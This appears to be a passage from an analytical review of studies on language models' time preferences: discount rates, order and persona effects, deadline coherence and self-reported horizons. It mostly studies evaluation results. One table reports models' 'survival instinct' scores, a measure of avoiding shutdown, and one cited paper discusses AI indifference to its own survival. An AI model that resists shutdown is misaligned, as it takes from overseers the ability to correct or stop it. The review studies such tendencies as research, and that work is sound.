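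Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it a little more than half the time, and their answers depended mostly on which option was listed first.

The percentages overstate GPT-5.4's patience because the returns for waiting were high. Even the smallest later sum, $100,000, offered a return of about 17% a year. GPT-5.4 accepted it 62.5% of the time and always accepted $300,000 or $500,000. Someone with the discount rate of the questionnaire's human controls (k = 0.013 per day) would have turned down the $100,000, so GPT-5.4 looks more patient than they were. It looks less patient than GPT-5, which was willing to wait for a return of about 5% in the litmus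 test.

Two other studies raise doubts about what such patience amounts to. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with survey results from 53 countries, using a formula with two parameters:

value = reward × β × γ^t, for any delay t above zero

Here γ works as in exponential discounting, and β is a one-time reduction for anything that isn't immediate. The models were near the patient end of the scale on both. But four of them, o3-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and a model listed as "GPT 4.0", had a γ above 1, so a reward would become more valuable the longer it took to arrive. Gemini's median β was 1.13, so a reward would gain value just by not being immediate. Models with these values would delay a payment for no extra money, which does not make economic sense but is part of the reason they scored as more patient than people.

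*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used small sums, with later rewards of about $25, $55 and $85, and varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting. A chooser who discounts in the ordinary way should wait more often as the extra money grows and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering, but nearly all the models in the litmus test were fairly consistent. The models may have found the litmus test easier because it always offered $100 now, which makes the return easy to work out.

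Fitted discount rates can also reflect errors that have nothing to do with time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates discounting separately from limited planning and from a tendency to repeat actions.

### The shape of the curve

In one experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and as much as $30,000 up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Because a hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential curve at long delays, the experimenters concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

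A hyperbolic curve doesn't by itself show that a model is far-sighted. A hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential curve that starts out equally steep, but its level depends on k. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 1 per year values $100 due in five years at $17, while an exponential chooser with a γ of 0.95 per year values it at $77. The hyperbolic chooser would value a reward more highly than the exponential one only if it were almost 90 or more years away, and the experiment stopped at five years. The estimated k shows how much weight a model places on the future, whichever formula fits better. Hyperbolic discounting is also an odd sign of far-sightedness because, unlike exponential discounting, it produces preference reversals.

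Another weakness of the trend with size is that the main analysis left out the inconsistent models. Hyperbolas fit better among the larger of the remaining models, but the analysis doesn't show how the excluded models weigh the future.

The litmus scores don't support simple hyperbolic discounting either. A hyperbolic chooser's implied yearly discount rate should keep falling as the delay grows. The rate was lower at one year than at one month for 14 of the 16 models. But for 12 of the 16, it was higher at five years than at one year; Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 5.7% to 9.0%.

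GPT-4o was the model with the good hyperbolic fit, but its discount rates differed from those a hyperbola predicts. Its one-month rate of 12.7% corresponds to a k of about 0.13 per year. A hyperbola with that k predicts rates of 12.0% at one year and 9.9% at five years, but the observed rates were 5.7% and 6.0%. The rate hardly changed between one and five years, which is closer to the constant rate that the exponential formula predicts.

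The high one-month rates may come from a small fixed charge for waiting. On $100, the difference between 12.7% and 5.7% a year is only about 58 cents over a month. If GPT-4o added roughly that much for any wait, its annual rate would be high over one month and ordinary over five years. The increase at five years is harder to explain. Perhaps the models compare short waits with savings account interest and long ones with stock market returns, but nobody has tested this.

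The two results for GPT-4o may both be right, because the experiments covered different ranges. One offered up to 30 times the immediate sum, so it could show the broad shape of a steep curve. The other changed the offer in steps of a dollar or less, so it could show small differences in interest rates. A model may also respond differently to an offer that looks like an investment than to one that looks like a psychology experiment.

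### From impatience to patience

The table compares the main results by showing what $100 due in a year would be worth today at each estimated rate. The questionnaire figures are rough, because the longest delay on Kirby's list is only about six months.

| Test | Chooser | Estimated rate | $100 due in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh, tokens | GPT-4 | 170% to 220% per year | $31 to $37 |
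| Goli and Singh, dollars | GPT-4 | 119% per year | $46 |
| Earlier dollar studies | People | 4% to 30% per year | $77 to $96 |
| Litmus test | 16 models | 3.8% to 11.4% per year | $89 to $96 |
| Kirby's questionnaire | Qwen3-4B | k = 0.0025 per day | $52 |
| Kirby's questionnaire | Qwen3-8B | k = 0.0016 per day | $63 |
| Kirby's questionnaire | People | k = 0.013 per day | $17 |

Much of the apparent change comes from which people the models were compared with. Goli and Singh called GPT-4 impatient because they compared it with people who would value the $100 at $77 or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues called Qwen3-8B patient because they compared it with people who would value the $100 at $17. If the two teams had swapped their human figures, GPT-4 would have seemed more patient than people, and Qwen3-8B less patient.

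Human discount rates vary this much because they also depend on the test. People usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and a modest premium for a short delay can equal a very high yearly rate. Someone who needs $35 in a month to give up $30 today is asking for over 180% a year, continuously compounded. Comparing a model's patience with people's is therefore informative only when both answered the same questions. Chen and colleagues made the cleanest such comparison among the studies here and found only a small difference between GPT-3.5 and people.

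The human benchmark can't explain the gap between the models themselves, however. GPT-4 valued the $100 at $46 or less, and the 16 models in the litmus test valued it at $89 or more. Several features of the test could have contributed to this gap:

- **Reasoning:** The litmus test asked models to think through the decision. When GPT-4 reasoned first about tokens, its rate fell to between 121% and 147% a year, which makes the $100 worth $40 to $45.
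- **Currency:** Using dollars instead of tokens had an effect of similar size.
- **Role:** GPT-4 answered as a survey participant, while the newer models chose for a user.

Reasoning and dollars each closed only a small part of the gap, and nobody measured their combined effect. The model's role may matter more, but it doesn't guarantee a low discount rate. Mráz and Shenk also had a user ask for advice, and Qwen3-32B's answers still required a later sum averaging 2.67 times the sooner one, over delays from an hour to ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, even a ten-year wait would require only about 1.65 times as much.

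The models probably changed too, possibly because of differences in post-training. If they did, most of the drop must have come between the GPT-4 of June 2023 and the GPT-4o of November 2024. GPT-4o already scored 6.7% in the litmus test, and the models released after it scored between 3.8% and 11.3%, with no steady trend. None of these studies gave both models the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

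Another possibility is that models answer according to the kind of question they recognise. Mazyaki and colleagues asked a model to explain its choices between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly smaller sums sooner. It replied that it had recognised a standard experiment on discount rates, recalled that people are hyperbolic discounters, and picked a switching point typical of such experiments. Ross and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorised answers from the original human studies.

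A model that works this way could give an impatient answer when a question resembles a psychology experiment and a patient one when it resembles a request for financial advice. This would fit the high rates from the survey-style tests and the near-market rates from the litmus test. The evidence is thin because a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. The explanation also doesn't fit Qwen3-8B, which gave patient answers to Kirby's questionnaire, one of the best-known psychology tests.

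## Whether the answers form a stable preference

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both looked patient on Kirby's questionnaire. If their scores reflect a preference, the models should also answer sensibly when an experimenter changes the amounts, asks for reasons or reorders the options. They often don't, although some larger models do much better.

### Turning down $620 for $31

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to play a 35-year-old with a stable job, reason briefly, and choose between $31 today and a larger sum in seven days. It turned down $85, and one reason it gave was "potential inflation". It also turned down $620, and the reason it gave was that money today provides immediate access to cash. Inflation would justify refusing $620 only if prices rose twentyfold in a week. Under the hyperbolic formula, that refusal implies a discount rate k above 2.7 per day, more than 1,000 times the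 0.0025 that the same model scored on the questionnaire with one-word answers.

The team ran the flip-point search on all 27 questionnaire items, with and without reasoning, and with a second persona, a 36-year-old heroin user in outpatient treatment. The table shows how many items had a flip point.

| Model | Persona | One-word answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Stable job | 26 | 10 |
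| Qwen3-4B | Heroin user | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stable job | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | Heroin user | 9 | 13 |

Most of Qwen3-4B's flip points disappeared when it reasoned before answering. It repeatedly wrote that money today is useful for immediate needs, even when the choice was between $19 today and $380 in 53 days. In Goli and Singh's study, reasoning first had made GPT-4 more patient, so written reasoning doesn't shift all models' choices in the same direction.

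The missing flip points are harder to interpret for Qwen3-8B. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat them as a sign of extreme impatience, but a model that always waits has no flip point either. When Qwen3-8B reasoned as the heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original offers, yet 14 items had no flip point. It must therefore have chosen to wait on at least nine of those 14, and it probably kept waiting as the extra money shrank to nothing. In one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

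The flip points that turned up imply very different discount rates. With one-word answers and the stable-job persona, Qwen3-4B's k had a median of 0.018 per day and a maximum of 0.657. A chooser who followed the hyperbolic formula would have roughly the same k on every item.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also count the sharpness of the flips against the models. As the heroin user, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but waited for $925. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model ran at temperature 0, so if it has a threshold, its answer must change at some particular dollar. The model's written reasons evidently did not determine its answers. Oddly, its reasoning supported only taking the money now at both sums. In another case, the model wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then answered "later" to an offer of $280 in 19 days.

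### What a persona changes

A persona is supposed to change a model's answers, so a shift alone is not a sign of instability. The shift should be compared with the difference between the groups of people that the personas represent. The heroin persona was based on the patients in the original human study, who were also receiving counselling and medication. Those patients had a discount rate (k) of 0.025 per day, about twice that of the control group.

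On the ordinary questionnaire, the persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, from 0.0025 to 0.0041 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 for Qwen3-8B. This factor is close to the human ratio, although the models' discount rates were far lower than people's. The increase is weak evidence, because the questionnaire has so few possible scores that a few changed answers could account for all of it.

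The results of the flip-point search were less like those of humans. Among the items with a flip point, the persona raised Qwen3-4B's median k for one-word answers from 0.018 to 0.033 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.057 to 0.002. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it often wrote that waiting would help with recovery. The real patients were also in treatment, yet they were less willing to wait than the controls. The same persona also chose $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, mentioning both buying drugs and avoiding relapse.

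Qwen3-8B seems to have followed a recovery story in some answers and an addiction story in others. A persona can also make a model choose on one feature alone. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates what models would pay for features such as a view. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a student, price alone predicted its choices, so the study could not estimate how the model traded money against anything else in that role.

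### Which option comes first

Both Qwen models are small, so their failures may be weak evidence about larger ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiment is a better guide because it covered 30 models, including several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model chose between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. It answered 960 prompts, which covered every combination of the three later sums, ten time limits (including "none"), two orders of the options, two label styles (a/b and x/y) and eight descriptions of the situation.

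Each model answered 48 pairs of prompts without a deadline. The two prompts in each pair differed only in which investment came first. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year investment.

| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
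| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever investment came second. It chose the ten-year investment in both orders in only 11 of the 48 pairs. Averaged over both orders, it chose that investment 62% of the time, which looks like a mild preference for the long term and hides the effect of order. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) is named after this problem.

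Indifference can't fully explain the answers that changed with the order of the options, though Mazeika and colleagues read such answers that way. Someone indifferent between $20,000 in six months and $300,000 in ten years would prefer $500,000 in ten years to the $20,000, and the $20,000 to $100,000 in ten years. Indifference could therefore let the order decide at most one sum in three, or 16 of the 48 pairs, but the order decided 37 for Haiku. *Sparks of Rationality* counts such answers as a failure of completeness, the requirement that a chooser be able to rank any two options. This describes Haiku better, since it seems to have had no ranking of the two investments in most of these prompts. Adding a "can't decide" option to the test, like the one Mahajan and colleagues offered for moral values, might show this directly.

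The order effect might also be a label effect. If the first option always carries the earlier letter, a model that always takes the second option could be responding to the position or the letter. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) separates the two by moving the labels and checking whether the choice follows the label or stays with the position. Grok 3 always took the first option, whatever its label. The letter "b" alone can't explain Haiku's tendency to take the second option, because only 24 of its pairs used a and b, but its choices could still depend on which letter comes later in each pair.

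The effect of answer order varies widely between models. In the study of what models would pay for a view, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no order effect. Answer order can also reverse a result, not just add noise to it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how their attitudes changed. When the experimenters reversed the answers under the same labels, the measured change usually reversed direction.

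### Labels and framing

Changing the option labels from a/b to x/y made little difference to most models' answers when the deadline was six months or ten years, which was when the investments paid out. At deadlines in between, it changed more answers in several model families.

The eight descriptions of the situation had less predictable effects. They differed in the role the model was given (an individual, a household head or a committee), how much reasoning it was asked to give, and whether it was told to stress tradeoffs or long-term thinking. The share of long-term choices changed by more than 20 percentage points between descriptions for some models and barely changed for others.

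Some of that movement is compatible with a stable preference. An instruction to think long-term is a reason to choose the ten-year investment, and a committee may have different aims from a household. Swapping the letter a for x is no reason to change the choice. Many wording changes fall between these cases. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that even small changes to the instructions could shift which of two items a model chose. Asking which item it would "select first" instead of which it prefers might favour items that come earlier in the alphabet, but most of the shifts had no obvious explanation.

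The inconsistency is larger between the investment test and the flip-point search. Qwen3-4B chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 97% of the time. Under hyperbolic discounting, turning down $620 for $31 implies a k of at least 2.7 per day. A chooser with that k would want nearly $400,000 to wait the ten years. Extreme present bias could explain both answers only if any delay, even a week, removed more than 95% of a reward's value, and the model's patient answers to the questionnaire rule that out. How patient the model appears depends on the test and on whether it reasons first.

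### Choosing under a deadline

The other prompts in the investment test gave a time horizon. In one example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the model must pick the option with "the greatest benefit for this time horizon". If the horizon is two years, only the six-month investment pays out in time. The coherence score is the percentage of times the model picks the six-month investment when the horizon is one, two or five years. The team leaves out the other horizons because a model could get those right by matching the horizon to a payout date or by taking the larger sum.

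The table gives the percentage of choices for the ten-year investment. A model that respects the deadline should score 0% in the first three columns.

| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
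| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 had coherence scores between 95% and 100%. Most open models about the size of Qwen3-4B or smaller scored below 50%, and Qwen3-4B itself scored 24%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version trained to answer without a reasoning stage, scored 50% by almost always choosing the investment listed first rather than by guessing. When the order changed, it chose the same investment in 6% of pairs at one year and in none at two years.

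The score treats the ten-year investment as worth nothing before it pays out. A real investor might be able to sell it after five years for much more than $20,000, so Qwen3-4B's answers are not clearly wrong if the model interpreted the question that way. That kind of interpretation can't justify the effect of option order on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers, because the order doesn't change what the options are worth.

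A high score also doesn't show that a model has a time preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% by applying the deadlines in these prompts, but when a prompt gave no deadline, its answer depended mostly on the order of the options.

### Does Claude use a ten-year cutoff?

The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year investment when the deadline was under ten years, and chose it about 99% of the time when the deadline was ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models applied a fixed rule, "under 10 years, take the short-term option", without working out which investment would pay out in time. The jump at ten years can't establish this, because the larger sum arrived after exactly ten years in every prompt, and a model that checked the payout dates would switch at the same deadline.

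Only the 20-year and 50-year deadlines provide further evidence. Both investments pay out before these deadlines, so a model that takes the larger sum with a ten-year deadline should still take it with a 50-year one. The chance to reinvest makes no difference, because at any steady rate of return the ratio between the two payments stays the same however long the investor holds them after year ten.

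Claude Opus 4.7 passed this check, choosing the larger sum at least 97% of the time and giving the same answer in both orders in 98% of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead chose based on the order of the options. This is good evidence that the two smaller models weren't comparing the investments consistently. It also doesn't support the explanation that they applied a ten-year cutoff, since they would then have chosen the larger sum at 20 and 50 years too. They may have been matching dates, since a ten-year deadline matches the ten-year investment exactly and a 50-year deadline matches neither investment.

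Opus 4.7 would give the same answer at every deadline in the test whether it used a cutoff or checked the payout dates. Different payout dates would show which it does. If the larger sum arrived after seven years and the deadline was eight years away, a model that checked the dates would choose the larger sum, but one with a ten-year cutoff wouldn't.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues rate GPT-5.4 as the closest to rational of the models they examined in detail, partly because it responded more to the size of the later sum. But it did worse than Opus 4.7 at the long deadlines, choosing the larger sum only 82% of the time at 50 years and changing its answer when the options were reordered in 27% of pairs. The evidence that GPT-5.4 reasons about these choices while Opus 4.7 follows a rule of thumb is therefore weak.

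### Paying more for a longer wait

A stable time preference also needs a sensible tradeoff between delay and money, which most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* lacked. The experimenters fitted a surface to each model's choices:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r)

Here d is the delay in days, r is the extra money as a fraction of the sooner sum, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, so the extra money it needs is:

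r = −(b₀ + b_d × d) / b_p

For anyone who discounts the future in the ordinary way, b_d is negative and b_p is positive, so r rises with the delay. For example, if b₀ is −1, b_d is −0.02 and b_p is 5, the chooser wants 32% extra to wait 30 days and 92% extra to wait 180 days. If b_d were +0.004 instead, the chooser would want about 18% extra to wait 30 days and about 6% extra to wait 180 days.

Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, yet its fitted surface showed it requiring less compensation for longer delays. Qwen3-8B's surface showed the usual pattern of more compensation for longer delays, but switching the model's reasoning on or off changed how much extra money it required.

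Models that reasoned before answering did score higher on more general tests of consistency, which covered four requirements of rational choice. The experimenters tested one of these, completeness, by presenting choices such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow in both orders. But a model could pass the completeness test and still treat delay strangely, for example by always preferring to receive money later.

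The experimenters also tried to make the models sad, either by telling them in the prompt to act sad or by using a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour one way. Sadness makes people less willing to wait for a larger sum. In several of the models, the share of "later" answers did not rise steadily with the extra money per day of waiting, and sadness did not reliably correct this. It is hard to say whether sadness makes such a model more impatient, because being more impatient means demanding more money for the same wait, and these models did not demand a consistent amount to begin with.

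An emotion in the prompt can disrupt a choice even when neither reward is delayed. When Qwen3-4B was told to act angry, it answered that it was indifferent between $20 and $30, reasoning that anger would make it stop caring about the options. It chose the $30 without an emotion prompt, and also when the experimenters induced anger with a steering vector. The prompt seems to have made it work out how an angry person might answer, much as Qwen3-8B tried to work out how a recovering patient would.

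### Evidence for stability

In some tests, the answers barely changed. Fish and colleagues repeated their choice between $100 now and more money later on six models, with 36 different names for the user. Differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation in the estimated interest rates, and the name had no significant effect. This shows that the rates aren't arbitrary. But a different name is about the smallest change one can make to a prompt, so we can infer little about whether the rates would hold if the model had to play a character or choose between investments.

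Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, tested stronger changes on nine open models, using questions about air travel, restaurants and consumer products instead of time. The models' most likely choices remained stable when the wording, order and temperature changed, and differed more between models than between prompts.

Comparisons between models may also hold even when each model's answers shift. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages. Changing the language moved the answers by about 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Claude Opus had the least extreme answers of the Anthropic models in both languages. If time preferences behave the same way, a study could fairly report that one model is more patient than another under the same prompt, even if both models' discount rates would change under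 a different prompt.

### Do people's answers move as much?

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, so some instability is compatible with having preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which 15 people rated AI replies and the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Across two pairs of prompts with the same meaning, rewording moved the average rating by 17.7 points, though only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

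By comparison, reversing the order of the investments moved the share of long-term choices by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 9 for GPT-5.4 and 77 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is very rough, because the survey measured shifts in ratings rather than in shares of choices and did not involve money or delays. Still, it suggests that the first two models are no more easily swayed than people are. The 77-point shifts in the other two are much harder to dismiss as the ordinary inconsistency that people show.

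Rios-Sialer and colleagues go further and say that their models lack the stable preferences people have. They point out that a single discount rate matched more than 90% of people's answers to Kirby's questionnaire, while the models' flip points were scattered. But the people answered only the questionnaire's fixed list, and on that list the models were almost as consistent. A single rate matched 96% of the control group's answers, 93% of Qwen3-8B's and 89% of Qwen3-4B's. A flip-point search might make people look less consistent too, although probably few would turn down $620 next week for $31 today.

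## What models say about their own horizon, and whether it predicts their choices

Asking a model how far ahead it cares takes one question, while estimating its discount rate takes dozens, and the estimate can change with the order of the options. The model's answer would be useful if it predicted its choices, but a model can describe its own patience fluently whether or not it does so accurately. There is little research on whether models' stated time preferences predict their choices. Studies of other traits suggest that when a model describes itself, it mostly describes AI assistants in general.

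### Ways of asking directly

Researchers can ask a model to state its horizon with an open question, such as "How far into the future do the consequences of your choices matter to you?" The answer is a length of time, but it depends on which consequences the model considers. A few weeks might be right for a user's exam and a century for a dam. A second option is to ask for a patience rating, such as how willing the model is, from 0 to 10, to give something up today for a larger benefit later. The rating has no unit, so nobody can convert it into a discount rate, and two models that both answer 8 may choose very differently. Researchers seem to have rarely asked language models either question.

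*Existential Indifference* (2026), which argues that a safe superintelligence must not care about its own survival, reports a related test. The prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, 100 times each, to describe what they imagined their existence would be like in a year, including their hopes and goals. Opus 4.7 used less future-oriented language than when it simply described itself, and the future it imagined included no longer being in operation. This is weak evidence about how far ahead the model cares, because the prompt set the date at one year and a model that expects to be out of service by then could still care about what happens afterwards.

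Several research groups use a set of two-option questions known as "myopic reward". Each question offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the smaller one. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) gives the example of one candy today or ten candies in a week. The question asks what the model itself would prefer, so the answer is partly a self-description and partly a hypothetical choice.

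Much of the research with this question set, including *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), tries to steer models towards one answer or the other. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) also report how four open models answer without steering. They sampled three answers to each of 100 questions at temperature 1, or ten answers for the DeepSeek model. The table shows how often each model chose the smaller, sooner reward, and its scores on two similar sets about seeking wealth and avoiding shutdown.

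| Model | Sooner reward | Wealth seeking | Survival instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.2% | 43.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 13.3% | 50.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 7.7% | 51.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 18.0% | 13.3% | 41.0% |

The DeepSeek model looks the most impatient, but it may just have been the least consistent. It scored close to 50% on all three sets, as it would have by guessing. When Kortukov and colleagues repeated each question ten times, the model gave both answers to most of the questions in every set. The other three models' scores differ much more between sets, so they are less likely to come from guessing.

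Even a reliable score on this set would show only how often a model takes the sooner reward, not how much it would give up to have it, so it would not be a discount rate. Under the hyperbolic formula, someone who takes one candy today over ten in a week has a k above (10/1 − 1) / 7, or about 1.3 per day, which is about 100 times the figure for people on Kirby's questionnaire. The percentage counts that choice the same as taking the sooner reward when waiting would add much less.

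### Telling a model to care about the future

Mazyaki and colleagues gave eight questions to 12 models, two each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Each question offered some money in one week or 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner sum fell by one cent per question, from 20 cents in the first to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait.

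A reply of 5 means that the model would take 17 cents in a week over 20 cents three weeks later, but would wait for the 20 cents if the earlier amount were 16 cents. Money that arrives three weeks later therefore keeps between 80% and 85% of its value. Mazyaki and colleagues call this share the discount factor, and on their scale it runs from 0.62 to 0.95.

Even the patient end of the scale implies steep discounting. A factor of 0.95 over three weeks is a continuously compounded rate of about 89% a year, which makes $100 due in a year worth $41 today. People with annual rates of 5% and 80% would both start waiting at the second question, so the list doesn't distinguish between them. Like the flip-point search, the list can also hide inconsistency, because the model gives only one switching point.

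The researchers repeated the list under 12 instructions. One told the model to be future-oriented and another told it to be present-oriented. From these two they calculated what they call the manipulability of time orientation:

manipulability = average discount factor when told to be future-oriented − average when told to be present-oriented

The highest possible value is 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same reply in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B gave scattered replies to the same question.

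Some models, including GPT-4o, gave less patient answers when told to be future-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues think these models misunderstood the instruction. They may instead have misunderstood the scale, because a low number means patience on this list. A model that associated "future" with later questions would give a higher number and look less patient.

A high score shows that a model follows instructions about time, which is useful in an assistant that has to adapt to its user. It doesn't show that the model is patient. A model that kept its own time preference regardless of instructions would score close to zero.

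Another instruction told the models to act completely as an AI agent or assistant, and DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini then favoured the later money. The same two models also favoured later money when told to be a finance minister, and sooner money when told to imagine living through a national disaster. They may have treated "AI agent" as another role and chosen as they expected someone in that role to choose. Mazyaki and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that models which understand time orientation "internalize" a future orientation for themselves as AI decision makers.

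The other roles had less effect. No model's choices depended on whether it was playing someone in Iran, the United States or Europe. It is hard to say whether any of the models resembled people, because Mazyaki and colleagues mention a human sample as a benchmark but do not give its size or results in the text of their paper.

### How the models explained their answers

After the models made their choices, the researchers asked why they had switched where they did. DeepSeek, which had switched at question 7, first replied that it "would prefer to wait" once the sooner sum fell to 14 cents. When the researchers asked how it knew that, it replied that it had no personal preferences, no sense of time and no use for money, and then said it had modelled typical human impatience. When it later switched at question 5, it explained that both answers were within the normal human range.

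Gemini's account changed in the same way. It first described its switch at question 6 as "a personal valuation" of a 33% return, then called the number only an illustration of an economic principle. Qwen3 answered 5 and later 4, and described both as common switching points among people. Grok switched at question 2 and argued that a 5% gain was just enough to justify waiting three more weeks. Mazyaki and colleagues write that only Grok based its answer on an interest or discount rate, although another reply they print includes a calculated return of about 3.7% a week.

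DeepSeek's explanation is probably not an accurate record of how it chose. The explanation puts the increase from 14 to 20 cents at about 30%, when it is 43%. According to the explanation, people are also more patient when both rewards are in the future. Both rewards on this list were, so by that theory DeepSeek should have switched earlier. The explanation describes the answer as moderately impatient, but taking 15 cents over 20 cents three weeks later implies a discount rate of about 500% a year.

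The models' denial that they have any preference is weak evidence too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied in the same way when Goli and Singh first asked them to choose, so it may be a standard chatbot reply. In addition, DeepSeek and Gemini denied having a preference only after the researchers questioned their first explanation. Their answers to "why" and "how do you know" contradict each other, and there is no more reason to believe one than the other.

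### Words and choices on other subjects

Research comparing what models say with what they choose has mostly covered values, risk and tasks. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete cases. They estimated how often a model endorsed a principle when asked in general and how often its choices in the concrete cases followed it. The two rates differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions covered morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few miscellaneous subjects, and time preference is not a named category.

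These numbers probably overstate the inconsistency, because some of the general questions don't match their concrete cases. One is whether *people* put attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner. In the concrete case, the model plays a man choosing between a very attractive woman and one who earns more. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still choose the higher earner without contradicting itself. A study of patience could easily make the same mistake by asking whether people should save for the future and then offering the model $60 now or $100 later.

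The size of the gap also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice for each of 24 models, once from direct questions about which of two values matters more and once from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

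When the models had to choose every time, the correlation varied widely between them. Allowing "Equal Preference" and "Depends" in the direct questions raised it, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, because this excluded comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. Also allowing those answers in the dilemmas lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because too few firm choices remained to make a ranking. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers it is allowed to give.

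Mahajan and colleagues ranked values and did not measure how patient a model is. Some of their dilemmas may involve a delay, because they were developed from 1,040 questions in the same collection as the myopic-reward set. Giving each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas did not reliably bring its choices into line with that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. Reminding a model that it described itself as patient might likewise not make its choices more patient.

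All of these choices were hypothetical. In Wang and colleagues' task experiments, 20 models had to do the tasks they chose, although the researchers stopped the output after 300 tokens for long professional tasks. When one version of a task was twice as long as the other, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative tasks of the same output length, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

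This shows that enacted choices can follow a pattern, but the researchers didn't compare the choices with separate self-descriptions, so it's unclear whether a model could have predicted its own pattern. The experiment also doesn't test patience. The longer task brought no larger reward, so a model gave up nothing by choosing the shorter one.

Consistent answers may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Rankings fitted separately for each model and subject correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But according to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models did not reliably perform better on tasks when offered their preferred outcomes as incentives.

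*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found a similar problem with questionnaires in games. It compared models' answers on 15 standard tests of preferences with their play in three games about shared resources and public goods. The tests did not consistently predict the play, although a mathematical model fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. The tests measured how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, but the comparison did not cover discounting. If the same is true of time preferences, a model's choices in one task with delayed rewards would predict its choices in another better than its answers to a questionnaire would.

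### Does a model know anything special about itself?

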